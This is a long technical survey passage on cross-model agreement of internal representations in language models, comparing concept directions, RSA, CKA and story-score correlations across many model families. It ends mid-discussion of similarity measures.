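In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg built a direction for pain in each of 25 models from five families. They wrote 200 sentences, half describing various kinds of pain and half describing things easily confused with it, such as fear or a painless bodily sensation. On held-out natural-language sentences, the models' AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, with a median of 0.98. *The Pain Axis* reports how well each model separates the sentences, not how well the models' rankings match. Two models at the median would have an expected rank correlation of about 0.69 if they agreed only on which sentences describe pain.

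One of their checks went beyond a yes-or-no distinction by adding sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels nothing. In all 25 models, these sentences scored lower on average than the painful ones and higher than all the other controls. The models therefore agreed on the order of three kinds of sentence, although the directions came from only two. These scores came from the last token of each sentence. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, as is done for story scores, the sentences about painless injuries moved closer to the other controls.

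A small independent project uses the right statistic, but on unusual texts. The LessWrong forum post *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human* describes a direction for "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B, built from 135 pairs of responses. Members of the public then submitted short texts meant to push the model as far as possible along the direction or against it. To score a text, the author put it in front of 16 neutral prompts and measured how much it changed the cosine between the model's activation and the direction. The author also built directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B from the same response pairs, and scored 80 of the submissions on all three models: the 30 most pro-human by OLMo score, the 30 most anti-human and 20 from the middle.

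The rank correlations between models over all 80 texts were about 0.45 to 0.61. This is weaker agreement than it seems, because OLMo's own scores defined the three groups. If a Llama model had kept the groups in order, its correlation with OLMo would have been at least 0.76, even if it had reversed the order of the texts within each group. The Llama models must therefore have mixed texts from different groups. For example, texts calling human beings "infinitely valuable" scored around 0.03 on OLMo but below zero on Llama-3.1-70B.

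Within the groups, the correlations between OLMo and Llama-3.1-70B were -0.45 for the most pro-human texts, 0.43 for the most anti-human and about zero for the middle. The author suggests that models may share a representation of contempt more than one of extreme kindness. That's possible, but with 30 texts per group the 95 percent intervals are wide, roughly -0.70 to -0.10 for the pro-human texts and 0.07 to 0.69 for the anti-human ones. People were also searching for texts that score well on OLMo, which favors texts that exploit its quirks and probably makes the models look less alike than they would on ordinary stories. The search alone doesn't explain the difference between the two ends, since people searched at both, though they may have searched harder at one.

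### Comparing whole activations

Researchers can also compare models on the same texts without choosing a concept. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) ran five small models from different developers on short texts they wrote themselves. The main analysis used 160 texts in eight categories, including factual statements, questions and emotional passages, and then a second set of 160 with entirely new content. They used RSA with texts in place of concepts. For each model, they made a table of the 12,720 cosine distances between the texts' average activations, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of tables.

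At the final layer, the average correlation over the ten pairs of models was 0.64 for the first set of texts and 0.65 for the second. The researchers shuffled the texts' identities within one model 2,000 times to estimate what correlations unrelated models would have. The shuffled correlations centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so the real agreement is far above what shuffling produces. Text length and word rarity don't seem to explain the agreement either. Differences in length or rarity correlated below 0.10 with the distances in four of the models, and at most 0.18 in the fifth.

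At the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token's starting vector, the correlations were much higher, at 0.90 and 0.93. Gabriel and colleagues don't count this as evidence of shared processing, and they seem right not to. A token's starting vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the average over a text is little more than a summary of its vocabulary. Two texts with many words in common will be close together in any model, whether or not the model does anything useful with them afterwards. (Whether common training data also contributes is a separate question.)

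Vocabulary could produce agreement on stories too. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies the emotion-story procedure to GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, older systems that give each word a single vector whatever its context. If honesty directions built the same way from these systems ranked the test stories much as Llama and Gemma do, vocabulary alone could account for much of the two models' agreement.

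In the Gabriel study, agreement fell to 0.33–0.45 in the layers between the first and the last. Researchers usually take concept directions from near the middle of the model, so the figure of 0.64 may overstate agreement in the layers that the story test would use.

Distances between whole activations measure something different from story scores. In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions carried at least 98 percent of the variation, so the distances there mostly reflect those two directions, whatever they represent. An honesty direction could point elsewhere and rank stories similarly in two models whose distances hardly match. Two models' distances could also match while their honesty directions rank stories differently, because a single direction contributes little to the distances when many others vary more.

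The fifth model, Mamba, is not a transformer. It compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token. For each text, the researchers checked whether its nearest neighbor among the other texts was the same in two models' final layers. In the first set, the neighbors matched 39 percent of the time for pairs of transformers and 23 percent for pairs that included Mamba, compared with 0.6 percent by chance. So models can agree without sharing a design, but a shared design may increase agreement.

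In an earlier attempt, the same researchers averaged the texts in each of ten categories and correlated the distances between categories across models, which gave 0.914. Much of that came from code and foreign-language text, which every model puts far from everything else. Without those two categories, the correlation was 0.808. When the researchers shuffled the category labels within each model, the correlation still averaged 0.627, because even random groups of texts differ in word length and rarity in ways that show up in every model. The real value was higher than only 95.2 percent of the shuffled ones, and the researchers did not build on it. Averaging stories by genre or topic before correlating the models could produce a high correlation in the same way.

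Models agree less on single coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 language models on 627 sentences and compared Pythia-160M with each of the others. They matched every coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. The average was 0.27. It was 0.25 after they randomly rotated one model's coordinates, which leaves the distances between sentences unchanged. The correlation was slightly higher without the rotation for every pair of models.

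A model's coordinates match across models slightly better than random directions do, so they are not entirely arbitrary. The result also suggests how much agreement to expect without a concept, since even a random direction has a partial counterpart among another model's coordinates, and the two sets of scores on new sentences correlate at about 0.25.

### Axes that should not matter

The published study closest in method to the story test uses pictures of objects instead of stories. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language encoders, networks that turn images and text into vectors in the same space. In each encoder, they took the difference between the vectors for two opposite adjectives, such as *modern* and *traditional*, and scored 4,950 grey three-dimensional objects along the resulting direction.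 They ranked the objects within each of ten categories, such as chairs or jars, and averaged the Spearman correlation over the 15 pairs of encoders.

The researchers used three kinds of adjective pair. Geometric pairs such as *tall* and *short* served as a check that the method works. Affective pairs, the real subject of the study, described the impression an object makes. Irrelevant pairs such as *loud* and *quiet* had no plausible connection to the shape of a grey object. The table gives the average correlations for each kind, including two variants of the method:

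| Kind of axis | Adjective minus its opposite | Same, corrected for unreliable scores | One adjective, nothing subtracted | Adjectives in a sentence template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Affective | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Irrelevant | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Random directions gave an average correlation of -0.003. If they had been the only control, the whole 0.36 for affective axes would have looked like agreement about style. The results for irrelevant adjectives suggest that the encoders would show about 0.14 of that agreement on almost any pair of words, perhaps because they have all learned some of the same loose associations between words and shapes.

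The same control would work for story rankings. Suppose Llama's and Gemma's honesty scores correlate at 0.8 over a set of stories. A researcher could score the same stories with each model's direction for a concept the stories weren't written to express, such as one of the coding-style contrasts in Feature Stories. If those scores correlated at 0.6 between the models, most of the 0.8 would probably have little to do with honesty. Random directions wouldn't reveal this, because they don't pick up general features of text, such as tone or formality, as real concept directions tend to.

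It's harder to find an irrelevant axis for stories than for grey objects, though. Honest and deceptive stories differ in more than honesty, so a direction for cruelty would probably separate them somewhat, which would produce some correlation. A researcher would therefore want to compare honesty with many control concepts, both over all the stories and within the honest and deceptive groups separately.

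These correlations can't be compared directly with correlations on stories. The objects in a category weren't made to illustrate two opposites, so the correlations aren't raised by separation between poles, which can produce 0.75 by itself. An average of 0.36 on objects could reflect as much graded agreement as a considerably higher correlation on a mixed set of stories.

The correlations behind these averages also varied widely. On the three affective axes that the researchers used for every category, the correlation was 0.51 for jars and 0.21 for bookshelves. Among the axes, it was 0.53 for *minimalist* against *ornate* but 0.14 for *natural* against *artificial*, no higher than for the irrelevant pairs. Unreliable measurement might have explained some of this variation, so Bux and colleagues estimated the reliability of the rankings by splitting the eight views of each object into two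 halves. Correcting for unreliability raised all the averages, but large differences between categories remained.

How much the objects in a category varied along the axis was a better predictor of agreement between encoders, with a correlation of 0.72 for affective axes. Some of this relationship is expected, because an axis along which the objects barely differ gives a noisy ranking. But the correlation was still 0.47 after the researchers adjusted for the spread of the scores and for measurement noise. This suggests that a low correlation between models' story scores may reflect the choice of stories more than differences between the models.

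When Bux and colleagues built the concept direction from the vector for *elegant* alone, without subtracting its opposite, the gap between affective and irrelevant axes shrank from 0.23 to 0.06 (fourth column of the table). Vectors for single words share a large component unrelated to the particular word, and subtracting the opposite removes it. Scherbakov and colleagues pair every concept with an opposite, which should have a similar benefit.

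### Written ratings are different evidence

*Same Text, Different Numbers* asked seven models from different developers to rate 1,946 conference calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. All the models got the same definitions and scales. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.52, but it varied by quality, from 0.85 for sentiment and 0.76 for innovation down to 0.32 for integrity, the rated quality closest to honesty. These were inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

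Much of the disagreement was about how to score what the models had read. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs. OpenAI's model rated the political risk at 0.75 and cited the tariffs as its reason. Qwen's model also mentioned the tariffs but rated the risk at 0.00. Both models picked out the same passage but differed on whether it counts as political risk.

Arithmetic errors also lowered agreement. The researchers asked for the share of words in each call that were specific, such as names, dates and amounts of money. This measure had the most explicit rule but the lowest correlation, 0.23. Some models gave total word counts of about a tenth of the true figure, and another gave more than twice the true figure. When the researchers substituted the correct word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47.

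A story score computed from activations avoids these problems. The researcher chooses the direction using stories already labeled honest or deceptive, so the models can't apply different definitions, and they don't have to use a numerical scale or count anything. Two models could therefore have closely matching honesty scores computed from their activations and still give quite different ratings.

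Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the answers. In the LessWrong project, the pro-human direction separated held-out examples perfectly at every layer tested. But when OLMo-3-32B was asked directly which of two texts was kinder, and then asked again with the order reversed, its answers were contradictory or gave no verdict on 58 to 72 percent of the pairs. It is a base model, not trained to answer such questions, so an assistant model would probably do better.

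High agreement in ratings doesn't prove that models share directions either. The models' sentiment ratings correlated at 0.85, but their written reasons for those ratings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.69, so they may have reached similar ratings from different features of the call. A rating can also draw on everything a model computes, including steps that no single direction captures. Comparing ratings tests whether models give the same judgment when asked, while comparing internal scores tests whether a direction the researcher picked orders the texts in the same way.

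### Which texts do models agree on?

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, developed a score for how similarly different models represent an individual item, which a single correlation over a thousand stories doesn't show. They rotate each model's activations on a training set to match the average across models as closely as possible, then recompute the average and repeat until it converges, which puts the models in a common space. They then apply the same rotations to new items and score each item by the average cosine between its activations in different models.

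The language part of the study pooled 12 models from the OpenLLaMA, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 series and used six-word sentences. After rotation, the nearest match to a new sentence in another model was the same sentence 55 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.33 percent by chance.

Models agreed most on sentences that described everyday scenes in common words, such as someone walking into a living room. The sentences with the lowest agreement included scientific statements, fragments and scraps of web text. The best single predictor of agreement was how probable the sentence is as a piece of language, with a correlation of 0.19 after adjusting for the other measured properties. Agreement was also higher for sentences about mental states (0.15) and sentences that are easy to picture (0.14). Whether the sentence was pleasant or unpleasant made almost no difference.

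These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation that the other properties leave unexplained. But the ordering of the sentences seems to be more than an accident of one set of models, since different pools of trained models gave moderately similar orderings. Untrained models gave an ordering only weakly related to the one from trained models, so most of the pattern comes from training.

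Gabriel and colleagues found a sharper limit to agreement when they rotated their five models' representations into a common space fitted on ordinary prose. They then took ten new texts of a single type and checked whether each text's nearest match in another model was the same text, which would happen 10 percent of the time by chance. The models matched commands and lists correctly 90 percent of the time, though neither type was in the fitting set, but matched mathematical expressions only 30 percent of the time. Prose full of numbers still reached 81 percent, so the difficulty seems to come from symbolic notation rather than numbers. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten texts of each type.

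Stories written by language models are probably among the texts on which models agree most, because the stories are fluent, mostly conventional, and about people with thoughts and intentions. Two models that rank such stories similarly might agree less on server logs, legal contracts or the working notes of a software agent, where a deception detector might be more useful.

Saha and colleagues' score covers the whole activation, so a story could score low even if every model rates it equally honest. Comparing story rankings is simpler and needs no common space. Spearman's formula adds up one squared rank difference per story, so the researcher can average that squared difference over all pairs of models and read the stories with the largest averages. If most of them involve white lies or unreliable narrators, the models probably differ in what they count as honest. If they are just the longest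 stories, the disagreement probably has more to do with length.

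## Are concept vectors arranged in the same way in different model families?

Model families agree most closely on how concepts are arranged relative to one another. Across Qwen, Llama and Gemma, a typical concept from Feature Stories has almost the same pattern of similarities to the other 1,035 concepts, with a median rank correlation of 0.987. The published correlations on texts are all much lower. But the 0.987 measures agreement on concepts rather than texts, and a few broad contrasts, such as good versus bad, could produce most of that agreement.

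### How RSA works

RSA correlates two models' tables of cosines between concepts. Take two imaginary models, each with a vector for honesty, admitting error, compassion and order. Four concepts form six pairs, so each table holds six cosines, which we rank within each model:

| Pair of concepts | Cosine in model A | Cosine in model B | Rank in A | Rank in B | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honesty, admitting error | 0.62 | 0.80 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
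| honesty, compassion | 0.35 | 0.47 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| admitting error, compassion | 0.28 | 0.41 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| admitting error, order | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| honesty, order | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| compassion, order | -0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so Spearman's formula gives 1 - 36/210, or 0.829. The models differ only in how compassion relates to order. Some researchers tabulate distances (one minus the cosine) instead of cosines, which gives the same correlation.

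The items in this ranking are pairs of concepts, so an RSA correlation doesn't measure agreement on stories. Suppose we shuffle model B's activations among the honest stories, so that each honest story gets the activation of another, and do the same within each of the other poles. The average activation at each pole stays the same, so the concept vectors, their cosines and the RSA correlation with model A don't change either. But the order of the stories within each pole is now random. Two models could therefore have an RSA correlation of 1 and a story correlation of zero within each pole, though real models are unlikely to be that extreme.

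### A thousand concepts in three families

Scherbakov and colleagues ran RSA on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. The strong agreement held throughout the middle third of the layers, and Qwen and Llama agreed more closely toward the later layers.

A single correlation over half a million cosines could hide concepts whose neighbors differ between models. The researchers therefore also compared each concept's similarity profile, the list of its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts, between models. In Qwen, for example, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm, but its median cosine over all the other concepts is 0.163. The researchers correlated each concept's profile between models and averaged the result over the three pairs of models. The median across concepts was the 0.987 given above,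 and nine in ten concepts had a correlation of at least 0.967.

Problem-solving concepts had some of the lowest correlations, with 0.868 for *exact closed-form solution* and 0.896 for *working backward from the goal*. Concepts about character and conduct toward other people had the highest, with *setting boundaries* and *active listening* above 0.994. One possible reason is that a mathematical procedure has little to do with most concepts on a list about ethics and safety. Its cosines with them would then bunch near zero, where small differences can change the ranks. The models may also really differ more on these concepts, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the correlations alone.

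Clusters of related concepts carry over too. An algorithm grouped the Qwen vectors by linking concepts that are among each other's nearest neighbors, without using the categories in the original list. The researchers then measured the average cosine within each group in all three models:

| Group found in Qwen | Number of concepts | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
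| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Admitting you don't know | 36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random groups of the same sizes have an average cosine of about 0.07. The algorithm picked these groups because their vectors are close together in Qwen, so the Llama and Gemma columns test whether the grouping holds in other models. The average cosines are only slightly lower in those two models, and the tightest groups in Qwen are also the tightest there.

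### Six broad contrasts could produce most of the agreement

The 1,036 concepts are much less varied than their number suggests. Scherbakov and colleagues scaled every Qwen vector to the same length and looked for the directions that capture most of the vectors' total squared length. They call these directions modes, and named the leading ones after the concepts that lie closest to them. The six leading modes look like this in Llama:

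| Mode | Share of squared length | A concept pair close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (good or bad) | 22.8% | earning trust against breaking trust |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | protocols against improvisation |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | authenticity against inauthenticity |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | influence-seeking against influence-avoidance |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | uncertainty note against certainty claim |
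| Traditionalism | 3.7% | conformity against independence |

Modes from different models have no common coordinates, so the researchers compared the concepts' loadings on them. A concept's loading on a mode measures how far its vector extends along that mode. Each of Qwen's first six modes has a counterpart in Gemma and in Llama, in the same order of importance. The loadings on matching modes correlate at 0.93 to 0.99, ignoring the arbitrary signs.

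To check whether "valence" was a suitable name, the researchers built a separate direction from Amazon reviews by subtracting the average activation on one-star reviews from the average on five-star reviews. In Qwen's middle layers, this direction has a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of the concept vectors, which lies close to the leading mode. That is far higher than the cosine expected between two random directions in thousands of dimensions. But the two are still about 73 degrees apart, so the leading mode is related to product-review sentiment but not identical to it.

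To summarize how evenly the modes share the work, the researchers computed an effective number of modes. If $p_k$ is the share of mode $k$, the effective number is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

which equals 1 if a single mode has everything and 1,036 if that many modes have equal shares. For Qwen it is 10.3. That isn't a hard limit, since it takes 46 modes to reach 90 percent of the squared length.

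These shares also show which modes dominate the table of cosines. The cosine between two concepts is the sum, over all modes, of the products of their loadings. In Llama, *earning trust* against *breaking trust* has a loading of 0.90 on valence, and *exploitation* against *mutual respect* has -0.80. Valence therefore contributes -0.72 to their cosine, and the other modes together can add or subtract at most 0.26.

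Over the whole table, mode $k$ contributes to the sum of squared cosines in proportion to $p_k^2$. Valence has a share of 23.8 percent in Qwen, so it accounts for about 58 percent of that sum (0.238² × 10.3 ≈ 0.58). The first six modes together account for about 90 percent, because every later mode has a share below 2.5 percent, which contributes little when squared.

From this we can estimate the RSA correlation between two models that share only the broad contrasts. It would be about 0.6 if they agreed on valence alone, and about 0.9 if they agreed on all six modes but nothing else. These figures are rough because they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones and ignore the average cosine. Agreement on valence can raise the RSA correlation in the same way that pole separation can raise the correlation in the story test.

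The median of 0.987 is above 0.9, so much of the finer structure must also match across the three models. But the finer structure can only move the correlation between about 0.9 and 1. If it correlated at 0.5 between two models, the RSA correlation would still be about 0.95. A stricter test would remove the six modes from each model's vectors, recompute the cosines and correlate them between models.

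### Emotion vectors in twelve smaller models

Three models of eight or nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) are a narrow sample. Jeong (2026) tested more model designs but fewer concepts in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. The study used twelve models with one to eight billion parameters, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 1B.

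Jeong gave each model short third-person passages for 20 emotions and a neutral category. He took the activation at the last token of each passage, averaged these activations for each category and subtracted the average over all 21 categories. For each model, he used the layer where the resulting vectors were least similar to one another on average. He chose each layer without using the other models, so the choice couldn't favor layers that happen to match another model. He then ran RSA on the 210 pairs of categories.

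Among the instruction-tuned models other than Gemma-3, the ten correlations ranged from 0.742 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.919 (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1), with a mean of 0.834. Jeong counts Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 as two of five "mature" families, although both come from Meta. Without that pair, the mean is about 0.82.

Different model families arrange concept vectors in substantially similar ways, but the base and tuned versions of one model agree more closely. Those versions had correlations of 0.918 to 0.985, with an average of 0.95. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 90 percent between versions of the same model and 70 percent between models. These results don't quite support Jeong's description of essentially one geometry, with differences no larger than those between the base and tuned versions of one model.

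The correlations are also well below the 0.987 from Feature Stories. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Jeong read only the last token of each passage, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues averaged across nearly all of each story and across 1,000 stories per pole, so the emotion vectors may contain more noise. A list of emotions also lacks some of the broad contrasts, such as order against chaos, that raise the correlation for the longer list. Rebuilding the vectors from a second set of passages would show how much of the shortfall comes from noise.

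The base version of Gemma-3 1B is the exception. Its correlations with the eleven other models were only 0.17 to 0.25, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. Nearly all its activations point the same way, which makes cosines unreliable for this model. The tuned version had higher correlations with the five other tuned models, from 0.53 to 0.63.

Jeong gives no significance test when discussing these correlations, because each emotion appears in 20 of the 210 cosines, so the cosines aren't independent. The title of one figure does include a p-value of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, but it is best ignored for the same reason. Jeong also leaves open why the models agree. Learning to predict text might lead any model to this arrangement, the models might have inherited it from overlapping training data, or it might reflect how human language describes emotion.

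### From Claude to an open model

Hollowell tested whether the arrangement of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reappears in Gemma 2 27B, a base model from another developer. He kept every choice the original researchers had disclosed and didn't adjust anything to bring Gemma closer to Claude. He compared Gemma with the published summaries for Claude, not with a full table of Claude's cosines, so this is not a representational similarity analysis (RSA) between the two models.

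One summary comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors vary most. In Gemma, the first component runs from *terrified* and *hysterical* to *optimistic* and *cheerful*, so it looks like valence. The second runs from *serene* and *nostalgic* to *playful* and *outraged*, which psychologists would call arousal, or how activated someone is. Both studies compared the components with ratings that people gave to 45 of the emotion words in research from 1977:

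| | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, first component | 26.7% | about 27% |
| Share of variance, second component | 13.4% | about 14% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With 45 words, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could easily be chance, since Gemma's 95 percent interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

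Two models can agree with people to a similar degree without agreeing closely with each other. The two models' valence scores for these words correlate with the same human ratings at 0.72 and 0.81, but the correlation between the models could be as low as 0.18. Their arousal scores could even have a slightly negative correlation. Equal shares of variance don't show that the models agree either, because each could have a component that explains 27 percent of the variance and order the emotions differently along it.

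Hollowell's comparison of groupings is more direct. He sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters with a standard algorithm, as the original researchers had done for Claude, and measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result depends on the algorithm's random starting point. Over 50 starting points, Gemma's groupings matched Claude's at 0.660 on average, although the grouping Hollowell reports in detail matched at only 0.547. Pairs of Gemma runs matched each other at 0.686 on average, so Gemma's groupings resemble Claude's almost as closely as they resemble each other. The clusters for joy, anger and fear matched best, while those for guilt, low mood and astonishment had different boundaries in the two models.

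Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67. The result holds only in the later layers, and when he repeated the analysis with just the 45 rated words instead of all 171 emotions, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Gemma's third component explains nearly as much variance as the second (11.6 percent against 13.4), and when two components are that close, changing the word list can easily mix them. The cosine between two vectors, such as those for *calm* and *serene*, doesn't depend on how the components are ranked, which is one reason to compare tables of cosines instead.

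Since Claude wrote all the stories, Hollowell also checked whether Gemma's arrangement appears in other text. From a collection of web text and conversations, he took the 723 documents that activated the vectors most strongly and scored every token with all 171 vectors. For each pair of emotions, he computed the correlation between their scores across the tokens. Over all 14,535 pairs, these correlations agreed with the cosines between the vectors at 0.907.

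Some of that agreement follows from how the scores are computed. The correlation between two sets of scores depends on the two directions and on how the activations vary. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation would equal the cosine between the directions, whatever the directions meant. Real activations don't vary equally, so 0.907 wasn't guaranteed. It shows that the arrangement holds outside Claude's fiction, but it is weaker evidence that the vectors capture emotion in ordinary text. Much of the arrangement is also present in Gemma's token embeddings, before the model has processed any context.

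### Does context move concepts in the same way?

A concept vector is an average over many stories, so models could share the averages while responding differently to each context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the effect of context in 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used single words instead of stories.

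The researchers put about 1,000 words into fixed templates. A neutral template is just an instruction to think of the concept, while others bring up its sensory properties, a typical situation, or the feelings it evokes. The researchers then subtracted the word's activation in the neutral template from its activation in one of the others. The resulting displacement is the direction and distance that the context moves the word.

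Words move in quite different directions. In the four models examined most closely, the main direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in displacements. In all four, abstract words had more varied displacements than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation from the average direction of -0.21 to -0.41, and words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less. Honesty and deception are abstract, so a single vector may describe them less well than it would describe a concrete concept.

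To test whether models share the pattern of displacements, the researchers predicted how context moves a word in one model from relations measured in another. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-7B a context moves *grief* much as it moves *sorrow*, and quite differently from *hammer*. The prediction for *grief* in Llama-3.1-8B is then an average of how Llama's other words move, with a large weight on *sorrow* and a small or negative one on *hammer*:

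$$\hat{d}_{\text{Llama}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j \, d_{\text{Llama}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

Here $d_{\text{Llama}}(w_j)$ is the displacement of word $w_j$ in Llama, and $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in Qwen. The researchers used 80 percent of the words for the averages and made predictions for the rest. Everything in the formula except the weights comes from Llama, so the method doesn't require mapping vectors from one model to the other.

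Predictions for Llama, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B all beat predictions made with shuffled weights at each of three depths. This held both for how far each word moves and for the direction it moves after subtracting the average displacement. Without that subtraction, a prediction could succeed just by reflecting the template's common effect on every word.

The shared pattern also appears outside the templates. Hu and colleagues collected 100 Wikipedia passages containing each of 40 words. For each word, they compared how the 100 activations are arranged in different models, using CKA, which correlates two models' tables of similarities between inputs. The values were mostly above 0.7 at matching depths. This test is closer to the story test than RSA on concept vectors is, because it compares individual passages. But CKA reflects all the ways the passages differ, and any one concept may account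 for little of that variation.

The researchers report that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, have displacement patterns closer to those of Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the set. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for model size. They caution that better models may also have better training data. Model family also complicates the comparison, because five of its 16 models are smaller versions of Qwen2.5. In addition, the 23 models were not all trained independently. For example, the three Ministral models were made by pruning and retraining a larger Mistral model that is also in the set.

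### Can one model stand in for the others?

Scherbakov and colleagues argue from their 0.987 result that one of the three models can serve as a proxy for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbors and how they cluster, "removing the need for cross-model validation".

That seems fair for those three models and those questions. Qwen, Llama and Gemma will probably all give the same answer on whether *admitting error* lies closer to *honesty* than to *compassion*. But we know this only because the researchers checked all three, and Jeong's results show that extending the conclusion to a fourth model is risky. In that study, neither the base nor the tuned version of Gemma-3 1B could stand in for the other models, even though it comes from the same developer as gemma-2-9b. The conclusion is also weaker for narrow questions, because the models agree least on procedural concepts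 and the broad modes can hide disagreement about fine distinctions.

The conclusion also does not extend to what the vectors do in each model. Scherbakov and colleagues multiplied each concept vector by the model's output matrix, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector promotes. They took the top 20 tokens for the same concept in different models and computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens in either.

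The average overlap was 0.028, compared with 0.001 for lists from different concepts. Two lists of 20 words that share one word have an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026, so the models typically share about one word in 20. When the researchers kept only English content words and ignored word endings, the overlap rose to 0.055, or about two words in 20.

The lists are more similar in meaning than their Jaccard overlap suggests. For *international agreements*, Qwen's list includes "joint" and "mutual", Llama's includes "agree" and "common", and Gemma's includes "collaboration" and "cooperation". These words are related, but Jaccard overlap counts even synonyms as mismatches. Some tokens are fragments or come from other languages, and each model has its own token vocabulary. The method is also approximate for vectors from the middle of a model, because it skips the layers that would normally process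 them before the output.

For these reasons, the low overlap is not strong evidence against a shared arrangement of concepts. But it does show that the arrangement determines little about which words a concept promotes. Concepts with nearly identical similarity profiles in two models shared no more promoted words than concepts with less similar profiles. The correlation between profile similarity and word overlap was -0.06, and 0.01 for the cleaned English lists.

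## How much agreement would the similarity measures report by chance?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated models would score. Unrelated models score about zero on representational similarity analysis (RSA), but they can score as high as 0.8 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), another popular measure. For rank correlations between story scores, the chance level depends on what counts as unrelated.

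### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of what researchers know about chance agreement comes from a dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models are approaching one representation of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) supported the claim with a survey of earlier examples of networks growing alike and a new comparison between language models and vision models. The larger the models were, the more closely the distances between captions in the language models resembled the distances between the matching pictures in the vision models.

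The evidence for the hypothesis depended on the choice of measure from the start. The comparison used about a thousand pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The trend was clear when they checked only whether each item had the same nearest neighbors in both models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes their remark that CKA, which uses all the items at once, showed only "a very weak trend of alignment", even between models of the same kind.

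### A global measure and a local one

To compute CKA, a researcher puts each model's activations in a table, with one row per text and one column per entry of the residual stream, and subtracts the average row. Calling the two tables $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every entry of one model and every entry of the other, and the denominator scales the result so that identical activations score 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it. If each model held just one number per text, CKA would be the square of the Pearson correlation.

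The local measure is mutual nearest neighbors. For each text $i$, the researcher lists the $k$ closest texts in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and finds the share that appear in both lists. The score is the average over all $n$ texts:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Here are three imaginary models that each place six stories on a line:

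| Story | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 11 | 21 |

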